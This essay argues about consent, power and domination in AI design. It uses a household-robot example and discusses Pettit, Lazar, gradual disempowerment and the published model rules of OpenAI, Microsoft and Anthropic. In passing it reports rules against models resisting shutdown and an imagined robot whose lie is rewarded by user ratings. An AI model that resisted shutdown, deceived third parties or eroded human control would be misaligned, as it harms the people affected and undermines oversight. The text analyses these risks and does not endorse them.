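# Consent as a design requirement for AI systems that act on people and learn from them

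## Consent, power and how AI systems learn from people

Consent is an act or state by which a person makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong them. A surgeon may open the chest of a patient who has agreed to the operation, but doing so without agreement would gravely wrong the patient. Medicine has the most detailed rules on consent, but doctors adopted them late. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) write in *Can AI be Consentful?* that under ancient Greek medical ethics, physicians were supposed to hide most things from patients, and that the modern rules took shape after the Second World War, with the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments.

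Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the issue of consent in two ways. AI systems act on people when they steer a robot's arm, refuse a loan or choose what someone reads next. They also learn from people, most of whom nobody asked for permission. Designers therefore have to work out whether they can build a system that puts nobody under its power, or its maker's, without consent. They also have to work out what consent could mean when a system learns from many strangers.

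Suppose Maya buys a household robot to clean, cook and carry. The maker is the company that designed the robot and trained its software. The operator runs the online service that updates the robot and receives its recordings, and is often the same firm as the maker. Maya is the user, who gives the instructions and clicked through the terms. Third parties are people whom a system affects but who have no agreement about it with its user or its maker. Here they are Maya's father, who has dementia; her eleven-year-old son; a cleaner; dinner guests; and a neighbour whose garden the robot's cameras can see from the kitchen. Any third party whom the sensors pick up is also a bystander.

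European lawyers use "third party" differently. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's (2016) privacy law, the neighbour in the recording is the "data subject", and a third party is an outsider, such as an advertiser, whom the responsible company has not authorised to process the data.

### What consent changes

Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, marvelled that a nod can remove barriers to what other people may do, and wrote that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, explains the mechanism with the example of a traveller, late for a flight, who asks to take a friend's car. The friend has a right that others leave the car alone, and the traveller has a matching duty. By agreeing, the friend waives the right, which also removes the traveller's duty. Taking the car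 may still be wrong for other reasons, such as if the trip is trivial and the friend's family needs the car that week.

Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, compares consent to promising. A promise puts a duty on the person who makes it, while consent gives a permission to the person who receives it. Some acts are permissible without consent. Nobody needs a neighbour's consent to water their own houseplants, and someone who takes a car without asking to get a sick child to hospital acts permissibly, even if they wrong the car's owner. Likewise, Maya's robot can dust her shelves without her guests' consent, but it needs her father's consent to lift him out of his chair, because it is his body.

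On Renzo's account, people need this power to carry out their plans. If they lacked it, they could not have surgery, let a friend in to water the plants or buy a pizza without somebody wronging them. Consent also benefits the person who receives it, because knowing what is permitted lets them avoid doing wrong. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, calls the usual autonomy-centred picture the "Gate Opener" and contrasts it with the view that consent makes a valuable kind of interaction possible.

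### A state of mind or a message

Philosophers largely agree on what consent does but disagree about what it is. Hurd and the legal theorist Larry Alexander hold the mental-state view, that a person consents by forming the right attitude, such as a decision to waive a claim, and that telling anybody only reports the consent. The behavioural view is that permission requires an outward sign, such as a word or an opened door. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022), a paper on software agents, identifies a problem for each view. Defenders of the mental-state view have to explain how a private thought can change what somebody else may do, while mistakes are the difficulty for the behavioural view, because people sign, nod and click without meaning it.

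Suppose a guest emails Maya that the robot may film the party, and the email lands in her spam folder. If consent requires the receiver to understand the message, the guest has not consented. Renzo rejects that requirement because people's control over their own rights would then depend on a spam filter. The philosopher Victor Tadros defends a weaker version, which requires only that the person try to communicate. He argues that a duty works by constraining someone's reasoning, so to lift the duty one must intend to change that reasoning, and nobody can intend that without trying to tell the other person. Renzo replies with the example of a parent who watches through a security camera as an estranged son takes money from the car. The parent cannot reach him, does not want him to become a thief, and silently consents. Renzo thinks the consent takes effect, though the son's conduct remains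 disrespectful, and concedes that some readers will see forgiveness instead.

The views disagree more when someone is mistaken about what the other person is willing to accept. Simons's *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, a study of the wrongs for which victims can sue, describes an escape artist, Harry, who announces that anyone may punch him in the stomach at a certain time and place. Penn, who envies Harry and hasn't heard about the offer, walks up and punches him. Simons takes the mental-state view and concludes that Penn is culpable but has not wronged Harry. Keiser's argument suggests that Penn did wrong Harry by running an unjustified risk of hitting an unwilling man, just as firing at random into a crowd is wrong even if the bullets hit nobody.

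Simons adapts an old lawsuit to illustrate the opposite mistake. A ship's passenger tells a friend that she does not want a vaccination, then stands in the queue and holds out her arm, and the nurse vaccinates her. The nurse is not liable, because most American courts protect a reasonable belief that someone consents, which lawyers call apparent consent. Yet the passenger was never willing, and Simons accepts that she has suffered a wrong even though the nurse is blameless.

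Keiser concludes that attitudes and signals each independently change what is permissible, and that context determines how much each matters. Renzo keeps a single ideal, in which the consenter has the right attitude and the other person is responsive to it. If the other person is not responsive, the consent is "defective" and that person owes something, perhaps an apology or an explanation. Keiser's account is more useful for a robot because its software has only signals to go on, so its designers must decide how much evidence it needs before it acts. Some signals will still mislead it, and someone must then answer to the person in the queue.

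### When consent is valid

A sincere yes does not always make an act permissible. Valid consent is free, informed, specific and open to withdrawal, and it comes from someone able to give it. Singh's table lists more detailed criteria, with a grouping borrowed from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and a case can fail on any one of them.

Consent must be visible. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a website cannot obtain consent through a pre-ticked box because, as the law firm White & Case (2019) summarised the decision, failing to untick a box is not giving consent. Consent must also be free. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) describe a photo-editing app that works only for users who switch on location tracking for advertising. Photo editing does not need this tracking, so their consent to it is not free. Finally, the person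 consenting must have true and complete beliefs about what they are agreeing to. Simons imagines a recent immigrant who has never seen a doctor and arrives for an examination without realising that it involves touching. Her visit is not consent to the touching, even if the doctor thinks it is.

Consent also requires capacity. Maya's father nods when the robot offers to sort his pills, and a minute later has no idea what it offered. Singh adds that people must intend what they are doing and pay attention to it, so a good deal of what they click late at night does not count as consent. The law must also allow the person to consent. Maya's son may understand the terms for voice recording better than his mother does and still be under the legal age. Some agreements are beyond anyone's power to make. Most legal systems refuse to enforce a contract to become a slave, according to the Routledge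 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998).

The person asking for consent must not have power over the person being asked. The European Data Protection Board doubts that employees can freely refuse cameras in their workplace, and the law firm Blake Morgan reported that the accounting firm PwC was fined €150,000 in Greece for relying on its staff's consent to process their data. Maya's cleaner is in much the same position when Maya asks whether the robot's camera bothers her. The Board does allow for cases where refusing has no adverse consequences, such as when an employer lets a film crew into the office and offers equivalent desks elsewhere to anyone who doesn't want to be filmed.

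Finally, nobody may obtain consent by deceit, as a salesman would by telling Maya that a live microphone was off. Ordinary judgement is a poor guide to whether a lie undermines consent. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compares people's judgements of such lies with those of eight language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Seven of the eight models rated what the paper calls a "material" lie as more important to the victim than an "essential" one, and seven also found more consent after the material lie. People lean the same way, contrary to legal doctrine. A robot that used such a model to judge whether someone had validly agreed would reproduce that pattern.

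Singh's table has no row for specificity or for withdrawal. The GDPR covers both: consent has to be specific to a purpose, and the Board treats it as a reversible decision. Singh contrasts the conditions in the table with "notice and choice", the usual practice in computing, in which a company discloses how it will use people's information and asks them to accept. Users cannot work out where their information will travel, and they cannot negotiate the terms. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Singh admits that software could not assess some of the conditions from sensor data and would need an extensive conversation with the person. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) find difficulties with consent well beyond computing. American law has come to rely more on consent, while inequalities of power and information make its value less certain.

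### Explicit, tacit, inferred and predicted consent

Maya consents explicitly when she says yes or signs. Consent is tacit when someone stays silent in a setting where everyone knows that silence counts as consent. Simons borrows the example of a chair who proposes a date for the next board meeting, asks for objections and hears none. European law does not accept tacit consent for personal data. Recital 32 of the GDPR, as reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent.

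Inferred consent is consent read from behaviour or context instead of an explicit yes. A patient who comes in for an annual check-up is almost certainly willing to have the doctor touch her, though she never says so. The inference gets weaker the further an act is from what is customary. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) describes a scenario in which a resident tells a home robot to "keep the house tidy", the robot passes the work on to two others, and the resident's belongings go out with the rubbish. Each robot may have interpreted the instruction reasonably, but most people would not think they had agreed to the result.

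Predicted consent is a forecast that a person would agree if asked. Simons, who calls it "presumed consent", gives the example of a camper who lays a sleeping bag over a shivering, sleeping companion, knowing that the companion has not agreed to it. Simons would excuse the camper because there was good reason to act without asking and no reason to think the companion would have refused. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected, in a debate about political authority, that counterfactual consent "is no consent at all". Simons answers that it has a real role in tort law, subordinate to actual consent.

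Doctors cannot ask unconscious patients for consent. Some bioethicists proposed predicting a patient's choice from data on similar people. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* recounts the critics' reply that care should follow the patient's own values, not those of their age group or race. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends a successor, a language model that developers would tune on the individual's own data to create a "digital psychological twin". Even if the twin were accurate, its output would be only a prediction, because the patient has not waived any rights. That prediction may be the best evidence available when nobody can ask the patient, which is a reason to use it then but a poor reason to use it on someone who is awake. People blur these cases by calling both "implied consent", a term that Simons's finished article dismisses as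 too vague to be useful, according to the abstract printed by LexBlog (2026).

Consent also differs from preference. In Simons's example, a host invites a dull acquaintance out of duty and hopes he will decline. If he comes, he isn't trespassing, because the host invited him. Conversely, a guest might enjoy being in the robot's photographs without having permitted them. Acquiescence is different from both. A neighbour who stops complaining about the camera because complaints achieve nothing has put up with it. Unlike the board members, she was never asked a question that her silence could answer.

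### Power over a person

Power over a person is the ability to change what that person can do, get or believe, whether or not anyone uses it. If the robot can lock the front door, it has power over Maya's father even when it leaves the door unlocked. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes three ways power works. It can affect someone's interests directly, as when the robot drops a hot pan on a guest. It can change their options, as when the robot locks the door. It can also shape their beliefs and desires, for instance if the robot chooses which news to read to Maya's father.

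Lazar measures power by its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of a life they reach) and its concentration (how many people one party can affect). Because small effects can add up, an operator that could shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent might decide a close election while having hardly any power over any one voter.

Who holds the power depends on control. If the robot follows fixed rules, Lazar would say that the people who set the rules have power and the robot is their tool. If the robot learns its own behaviour and its designers can't effectively control it, then the system itself very likely holds power. Lazar counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases, and adds that this implies nothing about whether they are conscious or morally responsible. Getting consent for particular acts does not necessarily remove this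 power. Some researchers have proposed robots that act only with consent, but such a robot might still be able to act without it. A person who is subject to that ability and has no control over its use lives under what philosophers call domination.

### Four ways a system learns from people

The most familiar way AI systems learn from people is through collected data. Developers gather text, pictures or recordings, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the model predicts or reproduces the patterns in them. Much of this material is scraped, meaning copied automatically from web pages, without notice to the people in it. AI systems can also infer things that people never disclosed. Pistilli and Trevelin retell the case of the American retailer Target, whose algorithm identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins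 and cotton balls. A customer who agreed to let the shop keep her receipts would hardly have guessed that she was disclosing a pregnancy.

A system can learn from its sensors. Maya's robot films the rooms it cleans, and the operator may use the footage to train the next version. Because the robot collects this data as it cleans, the dataset includes anyone who walks in while it is filming.

Users' ratings are a third source. Maya taps a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the maker trains the software to behave in ways that earn approval. She knows that she is rating, but the other people the robot deals with have no way to rate it. If the robot falsely tells her brother on the phone that she is out and she approves, the training rewards the lie.

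The last way is exploration, which means trying actions whose results are unknown in order to learn from them. The robot might wake Maya's father with music one morning and with a bright lamp the next, and keep whichever gets him up sooner. It learns by doing things to him. Asking for his consent beforehand is also awkward, because informed consent requires an account of what will happen, and the robot is trying the lamp because nobody knows how he will respond.

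## What it means to be under power one has not consented to

Suppose the maker of Maya's robot can lock her front door over the internet but has never done so. Whether the maker has already wronged her father, who lives there, depends on how strictly one reads the principle that nobody should come under the power of an AI system or its maker without consenting.

### Three strengths of the principle

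On the weakest reading, nobody may use power over a person without that person's consent. Under this use rule, the robot may not lock Maya's father in, hide his car keys or lift him out of his chair unless he agrees. The maker may keep the remote lock as long as it doesn't use it.

The capacity rule is stricter because it forbids anyone to hold power over a person without that person's consent, even if the holder never uses the power. The maker would have to remove the remote lock or get consent from everyone who lives in the house. The robot's arms are a harder case, because arms strong enough to lift a frail man can also hold him down. The robot could not enter the house until he consented to having it there, and his dementia may prevent him from ever doing so.

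The strictest reading is the influence rule, under which nobody may affect what a person does, gets or believes without their consent, however slight the effect. A robot that buys the bakery's last loaf changes what the next customer can get. Its greeting may cheer up a dinner guest, and its motor may annoy a neighbour into shutting her window. Almost anyone could veto almost any action, so a robot that followed the rule could do very little.

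### The argument and its premises

An argument for the capacity rule needs five premises:

1. People have authority over their bodies, their belongings and their basic choices, so others need permission to interfere with these.
2. An AI system that is able to interfere with them gives power over people to whoever controls the system, or to the system itself if nobody does.
3. Holding such power over people wrongs them even if the holder never uses it.
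4. A person's consent, and nothing else, makes it permissible to hold the power.
5. Designers can build AI systems that hold no power over people who have not consented.

If all five premises are true, designers ought to build systems that way. Without the premise about unused power, the argument supports only the use rule. It would support the influence rule only if "interfere" were stretched to cover any effect at all.

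Few people would deny that others need permission to touch their bodies, but it is less clear which choices deserve the same protection. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts four ways of interfering with a choice: removing an option, replacing it (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do one of these. The choices that most need protection are the "basic liberties", such as managing one's own affairs or moving house, and everyone must be able to enjoy them at the same time. A right never to be influenced fails that condition, because anyone who enforced it against a neighbour would stop the neighbour from speaking. Spoiling someone's plans by accident is not an injustice either. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, gives the example of a passenger who takes a Metro seat that someone boarding later always likes to sit in.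 The same goes for the robot and the last loaf. The idea that people have authority over their own lives therefore gives the influence rule little support.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose argument Hamilton recounts, doubt that algorithms put people under anyone's power in the relevant sense. They argue that algorithms have no will and so cannot be masters. Algorithms also leave less to the discretion of officials, whose judgement varies with hunger and mood, so a person might be freer under a program than under a clerk. But Sparks and Jayaram concede that a program may just pass on the will of its creators. If a bank lets an algorithm decide on loans, its officials must still answer to the people affected.

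Pettit adds that an agent must know it can interfere with someone to dominate them. If an unnoticed flaw would let the maker lock Maya's door, the maker does not yet dominate her father. An engineer who finds the flaw acquires that power immediately, even though nothing in the house has changed. Designers who want to follow the capacity rule therefore have to look for abilities that nobody meant to build.

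The premise about unused power is the most contested. The Romans called a master's relation to a slave *dominatio*, and they considered a slave unfree however much latitude the master allowed. Pettit generalises the idea, holding that an agent dominates a person's choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but lets them say what they like at election time. The worker speaks freely only because the employer permits it. The worker is dominated even if they are unaware of this, as Maya's father is even if he doesn't know that the remote lock exists.

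Other philosophers cited by Lazar think that freedom depends on the risk of interference. On their view, if the maker would almost certainly never touch the lock, Maya's father has lost almost no freedom. This disagreement matters less for AI systems, because the intentions behind software can change overnight. Lazar points to the change of leadership at Twitter in 2022. If a robot accepts remote updates, trusting it also means trusting whoever owns its maker in the future.

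Another objection is that almost everyone has unused power over almost everyone else. A stranger on a station platform could push Maya's father onto the tracks. Pettit replies that people need adequate security against interference, not absolute security. His test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Law provides much of this security, but social norms and the prospect of ostracism can also restrain the powerful. The capacity rule is therefore too strict as it stands, since nobody needs the father's consent to wait for a train beside him. Power wrongs people when its holder can use it at will and with little to fear. The robot's maker has such power if nobody would ever find out why the door had locked.

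Niko Kolodny, the critic whom Pettit's paper answers, thinks the main wrong is instead that one person ranks below another. He holds that only natural persons in genuine relationships can rank above or below each other, and that calling someone inferior to a collective body is a category mistake. On this view, Maya's father could have a complaint of this kind against his daughter but not against the company or the robot. Pettit's account covers collective agents, so it is more useful for judging makers and operators.

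The premise that designers can build such systems is an engineering claim, and it is already doubtful for a household robot whose arms can lift a person. The remaining premise is that only consent makes power permissible.

### Whether consent is necessary

Political philosophers have long argued over the same premise, which they call the consent of the governed. John Locke wrote in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, and that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it. Few subjects had expressly agreed to be governed, so Locke argued that people who own land in a country, lodge there for a week or merely travel on its roads tacitly consent to obey its laws while they are there.

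David Hume replied to Locke in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume compared this to saying that a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on board, though he was carried onto the ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off. The objection also applies to software. Someone who cannot apply for a job or see a doctor without using a particular company's system is more like Hume's passenger than Locke's traveller.

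Hanna Pitkin's *Obligation and Consent* (1965) argued that if merely being in a country counts as consent, then everyone there has consented, whether the government is good or bad, and consent no longer explains why anyone should obey. Pitkin concluded that what matters is whether a government deserves consent. Predicting that people would consent does not settle that, since a tyrant might correctly predict that frightened subjects would say yes and still not deserve their consent.

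The philosopher A. John Simmons keeps Locke's premise and accepts that hardly any government is legitimate. Most theorists instead look for something other than individual consent that could make power legitimate. In Pettit's tradition, this is control by the people subject to it. A democratic government interferes with people who voted against it, but they can contest its decisions in court and help to remove it.

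Lazar develops a similar view for AI. Using power over people, even for good ends, raises objections based on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. To answer these objections, a system's owners must use the power for justified ends ("what"), follow proper procedures ("how"), and have the authority to use it ("who"). Proper procedures include treating like cases alike, giving reasons that people can understand, and letting people challenge decisions. Lazar thinks that companies and governments using AI have fallen well short on procedure.

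Some kinds of power could not work if they required each person's consent. A court that uses software to assess defendants cannot let them opt out of being judged, and a speed limit that applied only to willing drivers would not protect people from the drivers who refused it. In such cases, contestation and accountability have to substitute for consent. A company that sells household robots or targeted advertising has a much weaker case for this substitution, because people can refuse these without undermining anything others are entitled to. If Maya's cleaner asks Maya's robot not to film her, Maya and the robot's maker cannot justify filming her anyway by offering her a way to appeal.

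### Whether consent is enough

People can consent to their own domination. Someone who agrees to be another's slave is still subject to the master's will, so the agreement has not removed what was wrong with the power. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the principle of freedom cannot require that people be free not to be free. A patient who agrees to an operation permits one act and can change their mind until the anaesthetic takes effect, but someone who grants ongoing power over themselves keeps a check on it only if they can revoke it.

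People sometimes want to give up that check. Pettit notes, in a passage that Hamilton quotes, that an alcoholic may thank you for locking the drinks cupboard. OpenAI had to settle a similar case in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), discusses a user who tells a model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The model orders the cake if the user mentions the earlier instruction and overrides it, and otherwise checks first. Mowshowitz would let people bind themselves more firmly, at least by making the override take a lot of effort. OpenAI's default protects people against domination by keeping them in control at every moment, but it gives little help to someone trying to avoid sugar.

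Take-it-or-leave-it terms cause a more common problem. Lazar gives the example of a car lease written as a "smart contract", a program that carries out its own penalty clauses. If the driver misses a payment, the car stops working until payments resume, whereas an ordinary lender has to rely on debt collection, which often fails. The driver signs either lease, but the lender has far more power under the automated one. Companies that run chatbots and image generators similarly apply vague terms of service automatically, with no appeal, which Lazar calls governing the users. Exclusion by design can also be a form of power as well as a protection against it. When Meta put a four-foot boundary around the avatars in its virtual world, it made one kind of assault impossible by deciding what everyone there could do.

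People can have grounds for complaint about a technology even when they are free not to use it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google developed a way for phones to record close contacts, and they chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. In most democracies people were free not to install the apps. Lazar objects that the companies decided for everyone how to weigh privacy against public health, when that decision belonged to public health authorities. An individual's consent to use an app does not give its designers the authority to make that choice.

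### Domination in a loan decision

AI ethicists have applied Pettit's idea to machine learning by dividing the people involved into developers, users and end-users. Developers include managers and outside experts as well as programmers. The user is the organisation that deploys the system, and the end-users are the people it makes decisions about. When a bank uses software to score loan applications, the bank is the user and the applicants are the end-users.

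One party has power over another if it can withhold an action the other needs to reach a goal. The bank has this power over applicants because only it can grant what they need. The bank relies on the software's risk score, so applicants also depend on the people who chose the software's data and acceptable error rate. Each programmer has very little power over any applicant, but the developers and the bank together have a lot.

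This power amounts to domination if nobody has to answer for how it is used. Suppose a bank trains a system on past applications, and most of those from one postcode failed. The system learns to reject new ones from there, and the bank may then train the next version on those rejections. A rejected applicant may be unable to find out that the postcode was decisive, and the bank's staff may not know either. The developers never wrote a rule about postcodes, so each party can blame another.

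The applicant is more severely dominated if there is only one bank in reach, or if they need the money for a home rather than for spare cash. The domination is less severe if the bank makes a named person responsible for everything the system produces.

In principle, giving everyone equal power over the system would end domination, but most people have neither the skill nor the wish to help run a bank's software. The alternative is to hold companies accountable. Companies can adopt ethical guidelines without changing anything, so the checks have to include outside auditors. Designers can also practise what one might call design for non-domination, in which applicants take part in planning and testing and can contest decisions about data and error rates before the bank deploys the system. The main weakness is that the developers still choose which applicants to invite and how much those applicants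 may change, and being invited to comment does not give applicants the right to block the system.

Consent plays almost no part in this remedy. An applicant who agrees to automated scoring because there is no other way to get a loan is still dominated, and is much less protected than one who never agreed but can make a loan officer reopen the case. The scheme covers only end-users, who must be the system's targets, so it would include Maya's father but not the neighbour whom the robot films through the kitchen window.

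Holding one bank or one court accountable can also miss power held at a higher level. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. The chief executive of the company that made it could affect thousands of bail decisions across many jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Previously, nobody could have influenced so many decisions without going through legislatures or courts.

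### Power that no single act exercises

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control through ordinary AI adoption, without a sudden takeover or a coordinated plan. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well. This is partly because people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, so businesses mostly consist of people making things for other people.

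If AI does most of the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. Strikes lose their force, and people no longer have wages to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Losses of influence in one area also spread to others, as when a company uses its wealth to push law and public opinion towards more automation.

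Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

None of the three rules deals well with this. Each firm may lawfully replace its staff and each customer may gladly accept the cheaper service, so the consents can all be valid even though nobody agreed to the overall result. Pettit's definition of domination requires an agent who can interfere at will, and here there may be none. Lazar's distinction between "power over" and "power to" fits better, because people lose the power to affect how their society runs, whether or not anyone gains power over them. One person's refusal could not prevent this loss, so consent, if it has any role here, has to be collective,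 for example through legislation. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same economic pressures to weaken legislatures too.

The argument Kulveit and colleagues make depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly all kinds of work, and on redistribution preserving people's incomes but not their influence. A critic could answer that people can still vote without wages. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that governments have respected voters partly because they needed them as workers and taxpayers. They support their argument with a mechanism and historical reasons, and they call for research to estimate how far disempowerment has gone. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

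### What AI developers' published rules adopt

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec comes closest to the use rule, mostly on behalf of users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the order of authority: OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. One of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

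Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which OpenAI tells its models to help users reflect, but not to treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". This amounts to a rule against treating predicted consent as consent. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model ordering a takeaway notices in an old email that the user has a severe peanut allergy. It should ask the user before telling the restaurant, because the user shared that information with somebody else. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a less strict case, in which a model comparing job offers may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier if it shows its assumptions and lets the user correct them.

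OpenAI protects people other than the user differently. It wants its models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of those affected, but neither involves asking those people. The company also moved its principle on controlling side effects from the "root" level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an AI model made by Anthropic, that it made no practical difference. Users can now waive this default even though side effects often fall on third parties.

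The *Model Spec* (2025) sets some limits that no user can waive, including bans on using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance or for manipulation at scale. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged in the new version. OpenAI does not train its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own judgement because, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company would then be deciding moral questions for everyone. This is a good reason, but OpenAI still writes the boundaries. The company also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

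Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 applies something like the capacity rule to its models. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that they must be "subordinate, aligned, and contained", and they may not resist shutdown or expand their own goals. The company does not apply the same limit to itself. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) ranks Microsoft's code first, then the operator's policies, then the user's instructions. The code also bans harmful manipulation at scale and mass surveillance of civilians, no matter who asks for them.

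One of Microsoft's planned tests limits what users can consent to. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a test of whether a model declines to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user. If Maya asked such a model to decide whether her father should go into a care home, it should leave the decision to her. Microsoft also held focus groups and opened the draft code to six weeks of public comment, so people outside the company could give their views but could not veto the code. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the code and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

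The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models deals most directly with power over whole societies. Claude should refuse to help any person or group concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic reasons that people trying to seize power used to need soldiers, officials and other staff, any of whom could refuse, and that AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. It wants Claude to provide the same check by refusing. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process or by fraud and coercion, whether they are acting openly, and whether courts, elections and a free press can still check their power. These are tests of accountability, much like Lazar's, and a government could pass all of them without the consent of the people who voted against it.

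## Whether an agent can be built to act only with consent

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski has sketched a household robot that does nothing until it is confident that its owner has given informed consent. If Maya bought one and put it in her kitchen, it would stand still, which is allowed because she put it there. It would have to watch her to learn whether it may watch her, a problem Demski would reduce with prominent warnings on the packaging. It would not take orders until it was confident that she had read the instruction booklet, which would advise her to start by saying that she consents to discuss what her commands mean. Without that consent, the robot could not ask what she meant, and it would often fail to act without explaining why.

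Maya could also invite the robot to discuss how they might work together. It would ask what she likes and where she needs help, but not the questions that would teach it the most about her, because someone who agrees to talk about chores does not expect questions about her marriage. Even asking whether a subject is off limits could be unwelcome, so the robot might have to wait for her to raise it.

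Demski's rough definition of informed consent is that the human wants X and understands the consequences of the AI doing X. Here X is a range of possible plans with a probability for each, since nobody knows in advance exactly what the robot will do. If Maya sends it out for bananas, X includes the usual route, a detour round roadworks and a small chance of coming home without bananas.

Demski's definition differs from the ordinary idea of consent in two ways. First, people can permit what they do not want, as when a host invites someone only out of duty, and the definition would not count that invitation as consent. Second, the definition mentions only one human. Maya may want the robot to photograph her party and understand what will follow, but that does not mean her guests consent. A robot that acts only with consent needs it from everyone whose permission the act requires, so its designers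 have to specify who those people are.

### Why an explicit yes is too much to ask

Demski rejects as impractical a simpler rule that requires the robot to get an explicit yes for everything. If the robot knows that Maya takes cream in her coffee, it should add the cream without asking every morning, even if she never stated a general rule. Under the strict rule, she would have to approve every movement of its arm, because any looser instruction leaves the robot some choice about how to carry it out. Words are also only one kind of evidence of consent. A glance may convey permission between people who know each other well, and someone under duress may say yes without consenting.

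Explicit consent reduces misunderstandings, so people often insist on it when the stakes are high. A robot can get some of the same benefit by rephrasing an order before it acts. One reader of Demski's proposal imagined a robot asking a user who says she wants coffee in bed whether she wants it poured there.

Two thought experiments show what the consent requirement adds. A golem suffers terribly at every moment but says that it wants to go on living. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering would kill it, while someone who cares about satisfying preferences would not. A second golem also hates every moment and would prefer to die, but it cannot admit this to itself and believes that it loves life. With enough thought it might realise the truth, but not for a long time. A machine built to satisfy deep preferences has a reason to kill this golem now. Demski's robot would let it live.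 The robot could talk to the golem about what the golem wants, but could not set out to persuade it to die. Even a perfect forecast of what the golem would eventually say is only predicted consent, because the golem has not yet agreed.

Some readers objected that a system that learned human values well enough would respect autonomy wherever people valued it, and they saw no reason to impose it on anyone else. Demski answered that the requirement is useful in case the system does not learn well enough. A robot that has misjudged what Maya wants will do less damage if she must understand and accept its plan first. The requirement also rules out most ways of changing her preferences to make them easier to satisfy, because these usually involve fooling her. But Demski conceded that the robot would still face nearly all the difficulties of learning human values. It has to infer Maya's beliefs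 to tell whether she is informed and her preferences to tell whether she consents, and people's beliefs and preferences are inconsistent.

### Every act affects strangers

Small disturbances in the air can eventually determine which hurricanes form and which cities they hit, so the robot's trip for bananas may change who loses a house years later. Demski thinks Maya can consent to the trip without knowing this, because there will be hurricanes either way and the trip does not foreseeably make them worse. If the robot chose its steps so that hurricanes would cause an economic collapse, she would have to consent to that separately. This explains how much Maya needs to know, but not why the robot may act without asking the people whose houses the hurricanes destroy.

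*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) describes a similar problem for moral theories with strong constraints against doing harm. Driving to the supermarket, for example, slightly changes the timing of other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person comes to exist. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act that affects 700,000 days in people's lives has probably altered a conception. Not every drive alters one, but each carries a significant risk of doing so.

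Everything the new person does then follows partly from the drive. Some people who exist because of it will cause fatal accidents, and others will take the place of people who would have caused them. The driver should therefore expect to cause many deaths and prevent about as many. If doing harm is much worse than failing to do an equal amount of good, the lives saved do not make up for the lives lost. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to rolling a pair of magic dice to win $1, when a low total will save a life and a high one will kill somebody. Constraints against doing harm forbid the roll, so they seem to forbid the drive too. Since that is absurd, MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that something is wrong with the constraints, or that people must devote themselves to improving the distant future.

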